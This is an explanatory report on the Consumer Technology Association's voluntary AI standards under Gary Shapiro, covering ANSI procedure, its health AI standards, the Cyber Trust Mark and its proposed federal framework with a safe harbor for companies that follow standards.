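# Gary Shapiro and the Consumer Technology Association's voluntary AI standards as an alternative to regulation

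## Gary Shapiro, the CTA and how a voluntary standard works

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is the trade group of the US consumer technology industry. It lobbies governments, publishes market research, owns CES, the large January trade show in Las Vegas, and writes technical standards, including a series on artificial intelligence. Gary Shapiro, who became its leader in 1991, argues that industry standards and companies' own risk management should largely substitute for binding AI rules. A voluntary standard is one that companies don't have to follow unless a law or contract requires it.

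The voluntary standards Shapiro favors are only partly an alternative to regulation. He also wants Congress to pass a national AI law, and the CTA's proposed law would give standards legal weight they do not have on their own. So it matters what a standard is, who writes it, and what gives it force.

### Shapiro and the association

Shapiro is no longer the CTA's chief executive. In March 2024 he passed the title of president to Kinsey Fabrizio, an employee since 2008, but remained chief executive (CE Pro, *CTA Appoints Fabrizio as New President; Shapiro Retains CEO Role*, 2024). He became executive chair on January 1, 2026, and Fabrizio was due to take over as chief executive on May 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *CTA Names Kinsey Fabrizio CEO as Gary Shapiro Shifts to Executive Chair*, 2026). Shapiro still used the title of executive chair in an October commentary on trade shows, where he put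 recent attendance at CES at more than 150,000 people, with 4,000 exhibitors (Fortune, *Gary Shapiro*, 2026).

The association had more than 1,300 member companies in November 2023, by Shapiro's count, and 80% of them were small businesses and startups. Haresign's *Enabling Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Brainstorming Session*, a slide deck that the CTA presented to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in July 2024, gives the same total and a count of more than 130 CTA standards. George Mason University's *Kinsey Fabrizio, '04*, an undated profile of Fabrizio as president, gives a lower figure of more than 1,200 members. Membership may have fallen slightly after 2024, but two round numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

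The Consumer Technology Association writes AI standards and also lobbies for laws that would reward companies for following standards. Plenty of trade groups do both jobs, and there is nothing improper in this. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the association invites companies to join a working group for market research, public promotion and "advocacy for pro-innovation policy". On the same page, it presents two senior members of its standards staff as "thought leaders" and warns lawmakers against "excessive regulation".

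Shapiro made the case to senators on November 8, 2023, at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with invited speakers. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association* (2023), he wrote that "consensus-based industry standards are critical to AI governance and regulatory compliance." He argued that existing product liability law can handle most AI questions, and that new legal guidelines should address real risks, not "theoretical or exaggerated scenarios," and protect AI developers from frivolous lawsuits.

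Shapiro supports the argument with his own history of the industry. In his account, American governments of both parties rejected older industries' requests for laws against new products, and innovation followed. He credits the CTA with securing the legality of the video cassette recorder (VCR), guiding the move to high-definition television (HDTV) and leading the effort to create "airplane mode".

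These cases support the thesis less directly than they appear to, because courts and agencies played a large part in all of them. The VCR was legal because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that taping a program at home to watch later was fair use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote the technical standard for digital television into its rules in 1996. In 2002 it ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new sets, and the association, under its earlier name, fought that order in court and lost. Airplane mode is the closest of the three to a pure industry convention, but it was useful because it helped passengers obey federal limits on radio transmission in flight. The history shows that an industry body can supply good technical answers within a legal framework set by others, but not whether it can do so without one.

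### How a committee makes an American National Standard

ANSI is a private nonprofit that coordinates standards work in the United States. It accredits the procedures of organizations that write standards, including the CTA, but writes none itself. It then approves individual documents as American National Standards, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a question-and-answer page. ANSI's rulebook for the process is called the *Essential Requirements*.

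1. The developer (here the CTA) files a project notice with ANSI, stating why the standard is needed and whom it is likely to affect. ANSI publishes the notice in its weekly bulletin. Anyone who thinks the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American National Standard has 30 days to say so, and the developer must then discuss the complaint with the people who raised it.
2. The developer assembles a voting committee, which ANSI calls the consensus body. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The developer can charge a fee so long as it is not an undue barrier, but it cannot make a vote depend on joining the association.
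3. The developer sorts the members by interest, at a minimum into producers, users and people with a general interest, and seeks a balance among them. ANSI's traditional yardstick is that no single category should hold more than a third of the seats when the standard concerns safety, or a majority when it concerns anything else.
4. The committee drafts the text and votes. Consensus means more than a simple majority and less than unanimity. Developers commonly ask for two-thirds of the votes cast, leaving out abstentions.
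5. ANSI announces the draft for public comment, for between 30 and 60 days depending on how easily people can get hold of the text. The developer has to consider each comment and reply to it. If an objection remains unresolved, the committee members see it and have a chance to change their votes.
6. Anyone who believes the developer broke the rules can appeal, first to the developer and afterwards to ANSI.
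7. Within five years of approval the developer has to reaffirm, revise or withdraw the standard. If it does nothing for ten years, the approval lapses.

Almost all of this concerns fairness among the participants. *American National Standards*, a page about ANSI's role, describes accreditation as a sign that a developer's procedures meet ANSI's requirements for "openness, balance, consensus and due process". ANSI's reviewers check that the committee heard a technical objection and answered it properly, but they do not decide whether the objection was right.

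So ANSI approval is weak evidence that a product is safe. A committee could follow every rule above and approve a standard that requires very little or nothing. A 2020 CTA health care standard, for instance, mainly defines terms. ANSI also doesn't test products when it approves a standard. A company that claims to follow one is usually self-certifying, which means nobody outside the company has checked the claim, unless it pays a laboratory or an auditor to confirm it.

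The CTA's accreditation does not make everything it publishes an American National Standard. Of the seven AI documents Haresign named in the 2024 slides, only five have the "ANSI/CTA" prefix that marks ANSI's approval. The guide to cybersecurity threats against machine learning systems is one of the two without it.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind companies

Some standards spread because companies that ignore them lose sales, as a manufacturer would if its plugs didn't fit any sockets, even without a regulator. This pressure is much weaker when buyers cannot tell whether a seller follows the standard, which is usually the case with an AI system's training data or testing.

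Contracts are a more reliable way to hold companies to a standard. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require it to meet a named standard, and a vendor that falls short is then in breach. Companies can also make promises to each other as a group. Haresign cited the industry's voluntary agreement on television energy efficiency, which goes with a CTA standard for measuring a set's power consumption. Parties to negligence suits also cite standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though courts do not generally treat conformity as a complete defense.

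A regulator can go further and make a standard binding through incorporation by reference. The agency names a particular edition of the document in a rule, and everyone under the rule must then follow that text, or the part the agency picked. This is common in the United States. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 generally requires federal agencies, where practical and lawful, to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own.

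Finally, a legislature can create a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets a stated condition, such as following a named standard. The company can ignore the standard, but then it loses the protection. The CTA asked for this kind of arrangement for AI in its 2023 framework for a federal law.

Both adoption and safe harbors need a government to act, which fits better with presenting standards as a way to regulate using industry's expertise than as a substitute for government action. The CTA mostly presented them to ANSI as a way to regulate. The title of its slides refers to a "public-private partnership model", and two of the three examples involve a federal agency.

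Over-the-counter hearing aids are the clearer of these examples. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that lets adults buy certain hearing aids without a prescription. The agency set the limits on how loud the devices may be and how much they may distort sound. For part of the acoustic testing, it adopted the measurement method in ANSI/CTA-2051, a standard that the CTA had published in 2017 for personal sound amplifiers. Manufacturers in this market therefore have to use a method that industry engineers worked out, but a public agency with the power to pull products off the shelves decided what the law would require.

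### The Cyber Trust Mark

The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark has gone less smoothly. It is a voluntary label for internet-connected household products, such as cameras and baby monitors, that meet cybersecurity requirements. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the FCC set up the program in March 2024. In July 2024, Haresign told ANSI that three draft CTA standards were being considered for incorporation by reference. They covered how to evaluate cybersecurity schemes, how the label should be designed, and guidelines for the bodies that check conformity.

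More than two years later, shoppers still cannot buy a labeled product. The FCC had chosen the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator, a job that includes recommending standards and tests. Neenan (2026) reported that the agency paused the program in June 2025 over the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. According to the FCC, CTIA Certification gave up its role as one of the label's administrators that August. UL Solutions stepped down on December 19.

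The FCC picked a replacement, the nonprofit ioXt Alliance, in April 2026. The agency said in its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), that its staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations and had not yet released them for public comment.

Work picked up on October 27, when the FCC asked for comments on how to run the program and put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge of it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Trusty hopes products with the Cyber Trust Mark will reach shoppers within a year. One proposal would make manufacturers renew their certifications every three years. The agency is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), and will take comments until December 23.

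The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), listed the security controls, the test methods and the public registry of products among the unsettled details. The program may still adopt the CTA's drafts, but so far their adoption is only a proposal. Much of the delay came from a dispute over one company's links to China, so it is weak evidence against voluntary standards in general. It does show how much a standard depends on the agency that is supposed to adopt it.

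Even if the program were finished, it would bind only manufacturers that chose to apply for the label. Those manufacturers would also get less legal protection than the CTA wants for companies that follow AI standards. As Wiley's lawyers pointed out, the FCC declined to create a safe harbor for participants or to override state law, so a company whose labeled camera gets hacked can still be sued.

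### Who sits on the committee

Once an agency can copy a committee's text into a rule, who sits on the committee matters to the public. Critics often complain that industry dominates. Writing a standard takes many meetings over a year or more, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend them all, while most patients' groups and consumer charities cannot. Those who attend write the first draft, and later comments from outside tend to change its details more than its purpose.

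ANSI requires a balance of interests and bans dominance by any one interest, company or person. If a producer packs a committee with its allies, opponents have grounds for an appeal, and the standards developer risks losing ANSI's approval.

The rules have two weaknesses, though. A standards developer whose committee is out of balance has to reach out to the missing groups, but it cannot make them take part, and an honest search that finds nobody may be enough. The second weakness, which matters more, is in the categories used to measure balance. In AI, the "user" of a system is often a business, such as an insurer, hospital chain or bank, that buys a model from a vendor. A committee of AI vendors and their corporate customers could therefore count as balanced with nobody on it who speaks for the patients or borrowers the system is used to assess. Vendors and customers do disagree about many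 things, and a hospital has its own reasons to want safe software, but their interests are still not the same as a patient's.

It is hard to tell how far this applies to R13, the CTA committee responsible for AI standards. The 2020 health care standard provides some evidence. ANSI's announcement, *New American National Standard for AI in Health Care* (2020), called the project "industry-led" and credited contributions from 52 "tech companies and trade associations". That wording somewhat supports the critics, since it mentions no patients' groups, universities or public agencies. But some trade associations represent doctors or hospitals, and contributing to a standard is different from voting on it. ANSI did not break the 52 down by interest category or report who cast the votes, and both are needed to check whether the balance rule worked.

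## The CTA's AI standards, 2020 to 2026

The CTA's first AI standards, published in February 2020, defined terms. ANSI/CTA-2089 covers general AI, and ANSI/CTA-2089.1 covers AI in health care. Companies were using the same words in different ways, and Electronic Health Reporter described particular confusion in telehealth and remote patient monitoring. The health care standard, which the CTA reaffirmed in 2025, defines terms such as "synthetic data" and "assistive intelligence". Later rules depend on these definitions, although definitions alone don't make a product safer. For example, a hospital can't hold a vendor to a promise about "autonomous" AI unless both mean the same thing by the word.

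### Trustworthiness in health care

ANSI/CTA-2090, published in February 2021, was the first standard in the series to put requirements on developers. According to the CTA (2021), the working group had members from 64 organizations, 40 of which it named. Most of those named were companies, such as Philips, Roche and BlackBerry. The list also includes the Federation of State Medical Boards and a health policy center at Duke University, but patients were thinly represented, with the United Spinal Association the only disability group named.

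CTA's 2021 standard, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, divides trust into three kinds. Human trust depends on whether people can understand and operate the product. Technical trust depends on the data behind it, including bias, security and privacy. Regulatory trust depends on companies obeying the law and institutions enforcing it.

A product has to meet every "shall" in the standard to conform, while a "should" is only a recommendation. The section on human interaction has eleven "shoulds" and one "shall", which is to make wrong output easy to correct. The section only recommends telling users how often the system may make mistakes. But the section on explanation requires developers to communicate rates of failure and success, and another section requires them to explain the model's accuracy in plain language. A developer would have to follow the stricter clauses, but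 the overlap makes the standard harder to apply than necessary.

The rules on explanation are the most useful part. The developer must describe what the model predicts and, as far as anyone knows, which clinical signs it relies on. The developer must also explain where the training data might not apply, such as to certain groups or regions, and how it will monitor the model's performance after release. Naming the type of model, such as a neural network or decision tree, is optional.

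The standard also has a scale of autonomy:

- **Assistive** AI offers information or a recommendation, and a physician makes the decision.
- **Automated** AI selects the diagnosis or treatment. The physician either approves it first or has a chance to override it.
- **Autonomous** AI acts without any physician intervention, and none may be possible.

Clinicians need more trust in a product as its autonomy rises and as the illness gets more serious. The committee made an exception for fully autonomous products, which need high trust even for minor conditions, because a small intervention can do serious harm later. Its example is low-dose aspirin, which people at risk of heart disease take as a preventive measure but which occasionally causes life-threatening bleeding.

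This scale places few obligations on developers. They have to state in the manual the product's level of autonomy, the supervision and safeguards it needs, and how to dismiss or correct it. The committee suggested trials to establish reliability, but it did not require more demanding trials for more autonomous products.

The committee also warned about "overtrust", the habit of approving the software's recommendations without thinking. If a clinician always agrees with a high-risk product, the software could send a reminder of its limits, or the hospital could require retraining. This is good advice, because a physician who approves everything has in practice turned an assistive product into an autonomous one. However, the committee wrote only that such monitoring "may be appropriate", so a product can conform without it.

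As an example of bias, the CTA describes a Canadian company that developed a speech test for Alzheimer's disease using recordings of native English speakers. The model treated other people's pauses and pronunciation as signs of the disease. To avoid such errors, developers must list a product's likely uses and mitigate the bias in each data set before combining the sets. They must also split their data at random into sets for training, validation and testing. This stops a developer from picking an easy test set, but the committee notes that it can't remove a bias that runs through all the data, because the validation data will have the same bias as the training data.

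The data security requirement is a single sentence telling developers to comply with the relevant rules, so it adds nothing to the law. The privacy section goes further. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, does not cover much of the data from fitness trackers and health apps. The standard lets a company train a model on data outside HIPAA only if the people it came from have opted in.

### A fall detector under the standard

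Suppose a company sells a wristband that detects when older people fall. A model reads the band's motion sensor and alerts a nurse at a monitoring center, who calls the wearer and decides whether to send help. The company trained the model on staged falls by 300 healthy volunteers in their twenties and thirties, because real falls by frail people are hard to record.

| What the developer "shall" do | What this company does | Can an outsider check? |
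|---|---|---|
| Describe what the model predicts | Explains that the band infers a fall from wrist movement | Yes, from the manual |
| State the level of autonomy | Calls the band assistive, since a nurse decides | Yes, by comparing the manual with the product |
| Make wrong output easy to correct | Lets the nurse mark an alarm as false | Mostly, though people may disagree on "easy" |
| Explain the limits of the training data | Discloses that the volunteers were young and the falls staged | Partly, since an outsider may not know of an omission |
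| Split the data at random | Shuffles the recordings | Only with access to the company's files |
| Set performance parameters and communicate them | Announces that the band catches at least 60% of falls | Yes, but the standard has no minimum to compare the figure with |
| "Make the right decisions on dataset composition" | Decides that young volunteers are good enough | No |

An auditor could object to training this model on young volunteers. The standard offers some support for that objection, since it cautions against using a model trained on elderly patients to diagnose breathing problems in children. But the company could reply that falls produce much the same motion-sensor data at any age. The standard would not settle the dispute, because it does not state how many older people the data must include or how large a gap in detection between groups would be unfair.

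The performance clause is easier to check but weak in another way, because the developer sets its own limits. If the wearers fall 200 times in a year, a band that catches 60% of falls misses 80 of them and a band that catches 95% misses 10, yet both can conform. The developer also chooses how far performance may slip before it notifies people. If it picks a 50% catch rate, the band could miss 100 falls in a year without anyone getting a notice.

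Disclosure still helps, because a care home could compare two bands and buy the better one if both companies tested against the same kinds of falls. The 2021 standard does not prescribe a common test. In February the CTA (2026) announced a project that may fill this gap. CTA-2142 will cover test methods and reporting for fall detection in everyday life, but not for systems in clinical settings.

The CTA did not present its 2021 standard as a replacement for regulation. A notice at the front states that the document does not claim to address all safety problems and does not prevent anyone, whether a CTA member or not, from selling products that don't conform. The section on regulatory trust contains no "shall" requirements for developers. It directs them to existing law and describes a public expectation that a regulatory system will ensure safe and effective products. *CTA Publishes New Standard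 for Healthcare AI* (2021), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, similarly pointed out that the FDA decides what a company must do to sell an AI medical product, and that trustworthiness is not typically a regulatory requirement. This fits badly with Shapiro's view that standards can largely substitute for binding rules, because the committee assumed that, at least in health care, the rules and their enforcement would already be there.

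### Tests before and after sale

In November 2024, *Health AI and Standards Solutions* described a CTA council that would plan "recognized and measurable" health AI standards, starting with predictive AI (Haresign, 2024). This kind of AI estimates something about a patient, such as the risk of breast cancer, and doesn't generate text or images. On September 10, 2025, the CTA launched the first of these standards, CTA-2135, which covers checks made before a product goes on sale (CTA, 2025).

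It is more concrete than the 2021 standard. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer Technology Association releases predictive health AI standard for developers*, a developer has to:

- disclose how it obtained its data, and the number, age and gender of the people included;
- report at least one measure of accuracy;
- explain the product's purpose and how to install and use it;

- test the model at other sites and in real-world settings, and report how the results compare with the original ones.

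The last requirement is probably the most valuable in the series. Models often do worse at a new hospital than on their developers' own data, and a comparison would expose this. If the imaginary wristband worked well for young volunteers and badly in care homes, its maker would have to report the difference.

Fierce Healthcare wrote that developers must "meet specific accuracy and explainability requirements", but the accuracy requirement it described is to publish a score, and it mentioned no minimum that a product must reach. If the standard lets developers report plain accuracy alone, a poor product could look excellent. For example, if two of 1,000 wearers fall on a given day, a band that never raises an alarm is right about 99.8% of them but detects no falls. That band would score zero on the F1 score, one of the measures that Fierce Healthcare gave as an example, which combines the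 share of real falls that the band catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Disclosing the race and ethnicity of the test population is only a suggestion, so a hospital may be unable to tell whether the people in the tests resembled its own patients. A plan for drift, a decline in performance as patients or conditions change, also appears to be recommended, not required.

CTA-2136 covers predictive health AI after it is sold. The project began in January, when the CTA (2025) invited companies to join, and took about 20 months. On September 9 the CTA (2026) announced the finished standard as a "risk-based framework" for monitoring performance and detecting drift, with more transparency about results and model updates. The association's product page, *Operations and Monitoring of Predictive Health AI Solutions*, acknowledges that the standard does not identify the real-world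 results that might require retraining. This is an important gap because a company has to watch for a decline in performance but can decide for itself how much decline is acceptable.

It is reasonable to leave the numbers out of CTA-2135 insofar as no single minimum would suit every product it covers, whether or not the FDA counts them as medical devices. A miss rate that is fine for software predicting missed appointments could be deadly in software predicting sepsis. Haresign, the CTA's senior director of technology and standards, told Fierce Healthcare that members liked the flexibility. But the CTA could set separate minimums for separate uses. It has tightened a standard before. According to Haresign, the industry complained that the standard for step counters was too easy to meet, and the CTA quickly made it harder. That is a good example of self-regulation working, but a step counter's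 performance is easy to measure, and CTA-2135 has no minimum to raise.

Both standards exclude generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. They also exclude AI scribes, which write up medical visits, and don't cover how developers train their models. In 2025 the CTA promised to address generative AI in a later version of CTA-2135, but its monitoring standard a year later also left it out. The CTA announced that standard alongside a survey in which 41% of consumers said they used AI, social media or both for health information. Much of the AI they used was presumably chatbots.

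Members can download both documents free. Nonmembers pay $90 for CTA-2135, according to CTA's *Performance Verification and Validation for Predictive Health AI Solutions*, and $96 for CTA-2136. These prices are trivial for a hospital, but a patient who wants to evaluate a company's claim to follow either standard has to buy the document first.

### The rest of the series

The CTA's other AI documents are mostly guidance:

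- ANSI/CTA-2096 is the main general standard. CTA's *Guidelines for Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) describes it as a set of principles and a method for reporting how a system follows them. In May the CTA (2026) announced that it was revising the document.
- ANSI/CTA-2107-A gives recommended practices for managing and protecting health data. CTA's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, its product page, calls it a "voluntary standard".
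- ANSI/CTA-2116 covers how to identify and manage bias in health care AI.
- CTA-2125 is about telling people outside the company which data and governance went into a product. It was still in development in November 2024, when Haresign listed it.
- CTA-5203 describes threats to machine learning systems and ways to control them. CTA's *Cybersecurity Threats and Security Controls for ML Based Systems* calls it a white paper. A companion document, CTA-2114, covers methods for reducing such threats, including attacks on models and their data, according to CTA's *Mitigating Cybersecurity Threats in ML-Based Systems*.

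The association had more than 130 standards in November 2024, and Haresign counted 31 of them in digital health. About a year later, Fierce Healthcare reported more than 150, with 30 in digital health and five specifically on health AI. CTA-2136 would be the sixth standard on health AI.

None of the CTA's descriptions of these documents mentions catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The two security documents come closest, but they cover attacks on a model rather than harm the model could do to the public. The strongest testing requirements, in CTA-2135, don't apply to large language models. A legislature that wanted to rely on standards instead of regulating frontier AI would have to find them elsewhere or wait for the CTA to write them.

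### Who uses the standards

Nobody, including the CTA, knows how many products follow the CTA's AI standards. Fierce Healthcare reported in late 2025 that companies declare their own compliance, and that the association neither reviews them nor awards a badge. The same article described "quick uptake" of CTA-2135, though it is hard to see how anyone could know this. Its evidence was Haresign's report of positive feedback from members.

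Public declarations of compliance by companies are also hard to find. CTA's *How AI Is Powering a New Era of Proactive, Personalized Healthcare* (2026) promotes CTA-2135 and praises three members' products, including a blood pressure monitor that screens for an irregular heartbeat. It credits members with "bringing these principles to life" but does not claim that any of the products conforms to the standard. This would have been an obvious place to mention compliance if many members were declaring it, though some may well use the standards internally without advertising it.

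One company, Trajectory Health AI, offers a certification for which it reviews health care models and programs using standards from the CTA and another organization, according to a press release by RadSite (2026). RadSite does not name any certified products in the release. It is an accreditation agency for medical imaging and sponsored a webinar on CTA-2135 with Trajectory. Its chief executive co-chairs the CTA's working group on health care AI, so the agency's enthusiasm for the standard is not independent evidence.

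URAC, which has accredited health care organizations for 35 years, launched a program for outside review of AI in September 2025, the same month as CTA-2135. About ten organizations had signed up by the end of the year. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx were the first three to pass. The list is short, but a hospital can check it. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that organizations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, while regulators are unlikely to require it if few organizations have it. The CTA's standards have the same adoption problem.

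The FDA could help by recognizing a standard, which lets a manufacturer cite conformity to it when applying to sell a device. It does not appear to have recognized any of the CTA's AI standards, but it has recognized documents from AAMI, an association for medical device standards. TechNation reported that AAMI's guidance on managing the risks of machine learning was the first AI-focused document the agency recognized. *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI ML Enabled Device Cybersecurity* (Arnett, 2026) reported another in February. The FDA uses a CTA test method for hearing aids, so it has no general objection to the CTA's work. CTA-2135 is only a year old, so its lack of recognition is little evidence of its quality, but the 2021 standard has had more than five years to be recognized.

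Independent assessments are just as scarce. Morrison Foerster's article summarized the 2021 standard for companies but did not test whether following it improves a product. Researchers would need to compare products that conform with similar ones that don't, which is hard without a list of conforming products.

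## The 2023 policy framework and legal protection for companies that follow standards

A company gets little legal benefit from following the AI standards of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). On September 13, 2023, the CTA announced a proposal that would change this, the National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework, which outlines a federal AI law (*CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards*, 2023). Companies would have to manage the risks of their AI systems, and those that certified their compliance with an accepted standard would get a safe harbor.

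In April 2023, two senators asked how the CTA's members were using the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January. The Consumer Technology Association (2023) replied in June that following the guidance should count as evidence of good faith, and that "an express safe harbor could enhance AI system development and deployment." But in comments to another agency, attached to the same letter, it said it was premature to suggest that AI needed "onerous rules" before voluntary approaches had had a chance. Three months after the letter, the CTA was proposing a light-touch law.

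### What the law would require

The NIST AI RMF divides risk management into four jobs. A company maps a system's risks by working out who will use it and whom it could harm. It measures them through testing, and manages them by deciding which to reduce and how. It governs by making particular people responsible for this work and checking that they do it. According to the Consumer Technology Association's *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, a short summary, the policy framework "would require" AI developers and deployers to adopt procedures for all four. The proposal therefore goes beyond voluntary action, since a company that refused would be breaking federal law.

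The summary also describes the framework as a way to get companies to "self-regulate". Both descriptions are fair, because the law would require companies to have a process but let them decide most of what it contains. Shapiro told senators in November 2023 that businesses could choose measures that suit the risks of their own systems.

Duties would vary by role. A developer builds a system and a deployer puts it into service. The Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024) describe a third role, the implementer, for end users who incorporate an AI system's output into their own activities. A lender that pastes a chatbot's assessment of an applicant into a loan file might be an implementer. In high-risk uses, implementers would also have to carry out the duties of developers and deployers. It is hard to see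 how the lender could do this, since it can't inspect the chatbot's training data.

Shapiro defined "high-risk" AI systems in a letter to House committee leaders (Consumer Technology Association, 2023). These systems make decisions "based solely on automated processing" that either have a major legal or similar effect on people or could affect their health and safety. Decisions about access to loans, education, housing or health care count as major.

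The word "solely" would exclude many systems that leave the final decision to a person. In the earlier example of a wristband that detects falls, a nurse decides whether to send help, so the maker could argue that the band is not high-risk. The argument is weaker for falls that the band misses, because the software alone decides that nothing happened. Colorado's 2024 AI act is broader, covering systems that are a "substantial factor" in an important decision even if a person makes it.

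The CTA has been inconsistent about who would have duties. In the House letter, and again in a May 2024 letter to Representative Ami Bera, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) argued that governance obligations should apply "only" to high-risk systems. Yet its summary lists a general duty to manage risk separately from the extra duties for high-risk systems, and in February 2024 it told NIST that the framework calls for "all companies developing AI" to adopt the NIST AI RMF. Because that statement came between the two letters, the CTA does not seem to have simply changed its mind. The difference is large because the narrow version would exempt most AI products.

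The CTA also wanted separate treatment for sectors with their own regulators. In June 2023 it asked for "express exclusions" from any new rules for companies that existing federal rules clearly govern, and Shapiro told senators that the framework takes such rules into account. Finally, the law the CTA wanted would override "all state and local regulations regarding AI". Shapiro pressed for this in the *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2024), warning of hundreds of state bills. If Congress passed such a law with weak duties, no state could add stronger ones.

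### Voluntary guidance and a mandatory law

In February 2024 comments on the generative AI companion that NIST was developing for its framework, the CTA insisted that the companion stay voluntary, without even an implicit obligation to assess risks. In July, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) told the Justice Department that flexible standards let companies use "all or part" of them, depending on their needs.

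These positions conflict with the framework less than they seem to, because NIST is not a regulator, and the CTA can consistently want NIST to give advice and Congress to require companies to follow it. But if the law requires a company to adopt guidance and lets it use only part of that guidance, the company can choose the easy parts. It is also unclear what a certificate of compliance would mean. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suits a safe harbor better because it has requirements that an outside auditor can check.

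The CTA was also wary of outside audits. It acknowledged that audits can reduce harmful bias, but warned that inflexible ones, including those whose results companies must publish or give to the government, may be costly and ineffective. It also worried that rivals would exploit the findings. It preferred to let businesses assess themselves and keep the results private.

The CTA was stricter about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It wrote that high-risk systems should go through this before deployment, and that the testers should be independent of the team that built the product, though they could work for the same company. The CTA also thought guidance on testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons would be useful, but its descriptions of its own standards do not mention that risk.

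### How the safe harbor would work

The safe harbor in the framework is for companies that have certified their compliance with an "accepted AI risk management or governance standard", in Shapiro's words. In practice it would go roughly like this:

1. Somebody decides which standards count as accepted.
2. A company chooses one, follows it and records how.
3. The company signs a declaration that it complies, or pays an outside body to examine it and issue a certificate.
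4. The system harms someone, or a regulator suspects a violation.
5. The company produces the declaration or certificate, and the law protects it.

When he addressed the senators, Shapiro did not say who would decide which standards qualified. If the CTA's own standards qualified, a committee that includes many of the association's members would write the requirements those members must meet for legal protection.

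Shapiro also did not specify what the safe harbor would protect the company from. It might block only penalties under the new federal law. His opinion that courts have handled product liability well supports this narrow reading, since it gives little reason to stop injured people from suing. But in the same statement he asked for protection from frivolous lawsuits and cited two 1990s laws that limit private suits, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

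The copyright law is the closer model. It protects online platforms from liability for their users' copying if they meet certain conditions, such as removing the material when the owner complains. Removal directly helps the person harmed, while a certificate of good risk management does nothing for someone the system has already injured.

### A missed fall in court

Suppose an 84-year-old woman wearing the wristband falls in her bathroom and breaks a hip. The band doesn't detect the fall, and she lies there for eleven hours. She sues the maker, arguing that it should have trained the model on falls by older people. The maker has certified that it follows a standard that requires it to describe its training data and publish the share of falls the band detects. It did both, and the published figure was 60%.

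Today, the maker could show a jury the standard as evidence of reasonable care, and the plaintiff could reply that 60% is a poor result. If a safe harbor covered private suits, the case would depend on how a company qualifies and how strong the protection is. A company might qualify through self-certification or outside certification, and the protection might be an affirmative defense or a presumption of compliance.

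| Rule | What the maker has to do | What the woman can do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity after self-certification | Show its own signed declaration | Very little, unless she can prove the declaration false |
| Immunity after outside certification | Show an auditor's certificate | Very little, though an auditor may have caught a false claim before the band went on sale |
| Affirmative defense | Prove in court that it followed the standard | Challenge the proof, using the company's files |
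| Rebuttable presumption of compliance | Show that it followed the standard, after which the court assumes it met its legal duty | Overturn the assumption, for example with emails in which staff admit that the band misses older people's falls |

Outside certification does little for her when the standard is weak, because the auditor checks only whether the company meets it. If the standard sets no minimum detection rate, a band that misses 40% of falls can pass. A complete affirmative defense has the same problem, because she loses once the maker proves that it complied. Of these four rules, only the presumption lets her win against a company that honestly followed a weak standard.

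Preemption could end a plaintiff's state-law claim even without a safe harbor. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also barred many lawsuits over devices that the FDA had approved. A ban on state "regulations regarding AI" might not affect ordinary negligence law, but Congress would need to make that clear.

Courts already give companies some credit for following standards. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a March 2026 article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc wrote that most states consider standards even in strict liability cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Following standards can also help a company avoid punitive damages, but it didn't in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), in which a baby died after a minivan's front seat collapsed backward. The company had followed the industry's standards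 but knew of the remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it.

Full immunity would save legal fees for companies that would have won in court anyway. It would most benefit companies that courts now hold liable despite complying with standards, including some that knew about the danger.

Fryc also claimed that courts are "already" using frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care, but the evidence for this is weak. The two decisions the article quotes on this point involve a school district and a cruise line. They support a prediction about how courts will decide AI cases more than a claim about how courts decide them now.

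### What the states have tried

Several states had tied their AI laws to outside standards by March 2026, according to Fryc:

| State | How the law uses standards |
|---|---|
| Colorado (2024 act as passed) | Deployers must run a risk program in line with the NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 or a similar framework. Developers and deployers that comply with one also get an affirmative defense. |
| Texas | Developers and deployers that comply with the NIST AI RMF or a similar framework get an affirmative defense. |
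| California | Developers of frontier models must disclose whether and how far they use recognized standards. |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Developers must disclose how they handle such standards. |
| Montana | Deployers of AI in critical infrastructure must have a risk framework that considers outside standards. |

Colorado was the first state to do this, and its act came closest to the CTA's framework because it both imposed a duty on companies and offered a legal defense to those that followed recognized standards. But a state working group proposed removing the act's references to outside standards. Under that proposal, a company that had adopted the NIST AI RMF mainly to qualify for Colorado's defense would lose its main reason for using it.

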